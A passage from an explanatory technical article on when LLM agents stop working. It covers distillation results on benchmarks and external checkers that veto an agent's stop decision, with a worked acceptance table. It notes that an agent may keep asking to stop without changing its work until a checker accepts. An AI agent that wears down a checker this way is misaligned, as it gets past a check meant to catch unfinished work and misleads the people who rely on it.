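The training tasks resembled those in TerminalBench, while SWE-bench Verified used a different kind of task and a different agent program. Full distillation lowered every student's score on SWE-bench Verified. The new method lowered the smallest student's score slightly and raised the scores of the other two.

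The methods differ in more than whose solution the teacher checks, because full distillation also trains the student on the beginning of each trajectory. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison with Qwen3.5-9B, changing only which model wrote the first solution. The teacher always did the checking, and the student trained only on the checking. The student reached 33.3% when the solutions were its own, between 31% and 32% when they came from other Qwen models, and 29.2% when they came from the teacher. This fits the idea that a student learns most from corrections of its own mistakes. The results for some versions varied by several points between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

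Better checking explains only part of the improvement. Averaged over the three models, the new method raised the share of correct first solutions by 5.5 percentage points, although the student had not trained on writing them. Changes after the first solution added another 7.2 points, calculated as wrong solutions that became right minus right ones that became wrong. This second figure doesn't distinguish an agent that stopped too early from one that noticed the error and failed to fix it, so the rate of premature stops could have changed by more or less than the success rate did.

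Over-persistence does not seem to have increased. On tasks that the untrained and both trained versions could solve, the new method reduced the average number of turns by 12% to 36%, but agents wrote much more in each turn. Dang and colleagues also saw shorter runs on some tasks after selective refinement. Only a small share of attempts, fewer than 2%, went from a right solution to a wrong one. The turn counts cover only successful attempts, so they leave out agents that failed because they kept going.

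### Giving the stop decision to another program

A developer can also have the program that runs the agent decide when the agent stops. Each time the agent tries to stop, the program checks the work and has the agent continue if the work seems unfinished. The "check again" prompt that Shen and colleagues tested is a weaker version of this, because the agent still makes the final decision.

In the medical experiments by Liu and colleagues, one model asked the questions but could not end the conversation, and a second model decided when to stop. This separation helped only when the second model had learned to recognise the information that mattered. Liu and colleagues trained the second model for conversations with one fixed questioning agent, so changing that agent could require retraining.

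An external check can both prevent early stops and cause over-persistence. In a hypothetical example, an agent asks to stop in 100 attempts, 40 finished and 60 unfinished. A checker that accepts 90% of the finished attempts and 10% of the unfinished ones would block 54 early stops, but it would also make the agent continue in 4 attempts that were already finished.

| | Checker accepts the stop | Checker sends the agent back |
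|---|---|---|
| **Finished** | 36 | 4 |
| **Unfinished** | 6 | 54 |

The check reduces the number of false stops from 60 to 6, at least at first. Whether the agent then completes more tasks depends on why it stopped in the other 54 attempts. It may be able to finish if it stopped because of a misleading cue, but if it didn't know how to continue, the check only delays the failure.

Some agents may ask to stop again without changing anything. If the checker judges each request independently, an unfinished attempt has a $1-0.9^5$ chance, or about 41%, of being accepted within five requests. If the checker always gives the same answer to the same work, repeated requests don't help, but the four finished attempts then can't end until they reach the interaction limit, and an agent that keeps working may spoil a correct result.

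Some of these drawbacks appeared when a program checked GPT-6 Astra's decisions to stop in navigation tasks and when Pan and colleagues added a judge to their web agent. A checker that reads the environment's state would be more reliable than a language model that reads a record of the attempt, but it needs a success criterion that someone can write in advance. It also needs a way for the agent to report that it can't complete the task.

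To find out whether an external check works, a developer would have to record each of the agent's requests to stop and the true state of the task at that point. The developer could then count the premature stops the checker blocked, the correct stops it blocked by mistake, and the extra steps the agent took. Following each run to its end after a block would also show how often the agent went on to finish the task.
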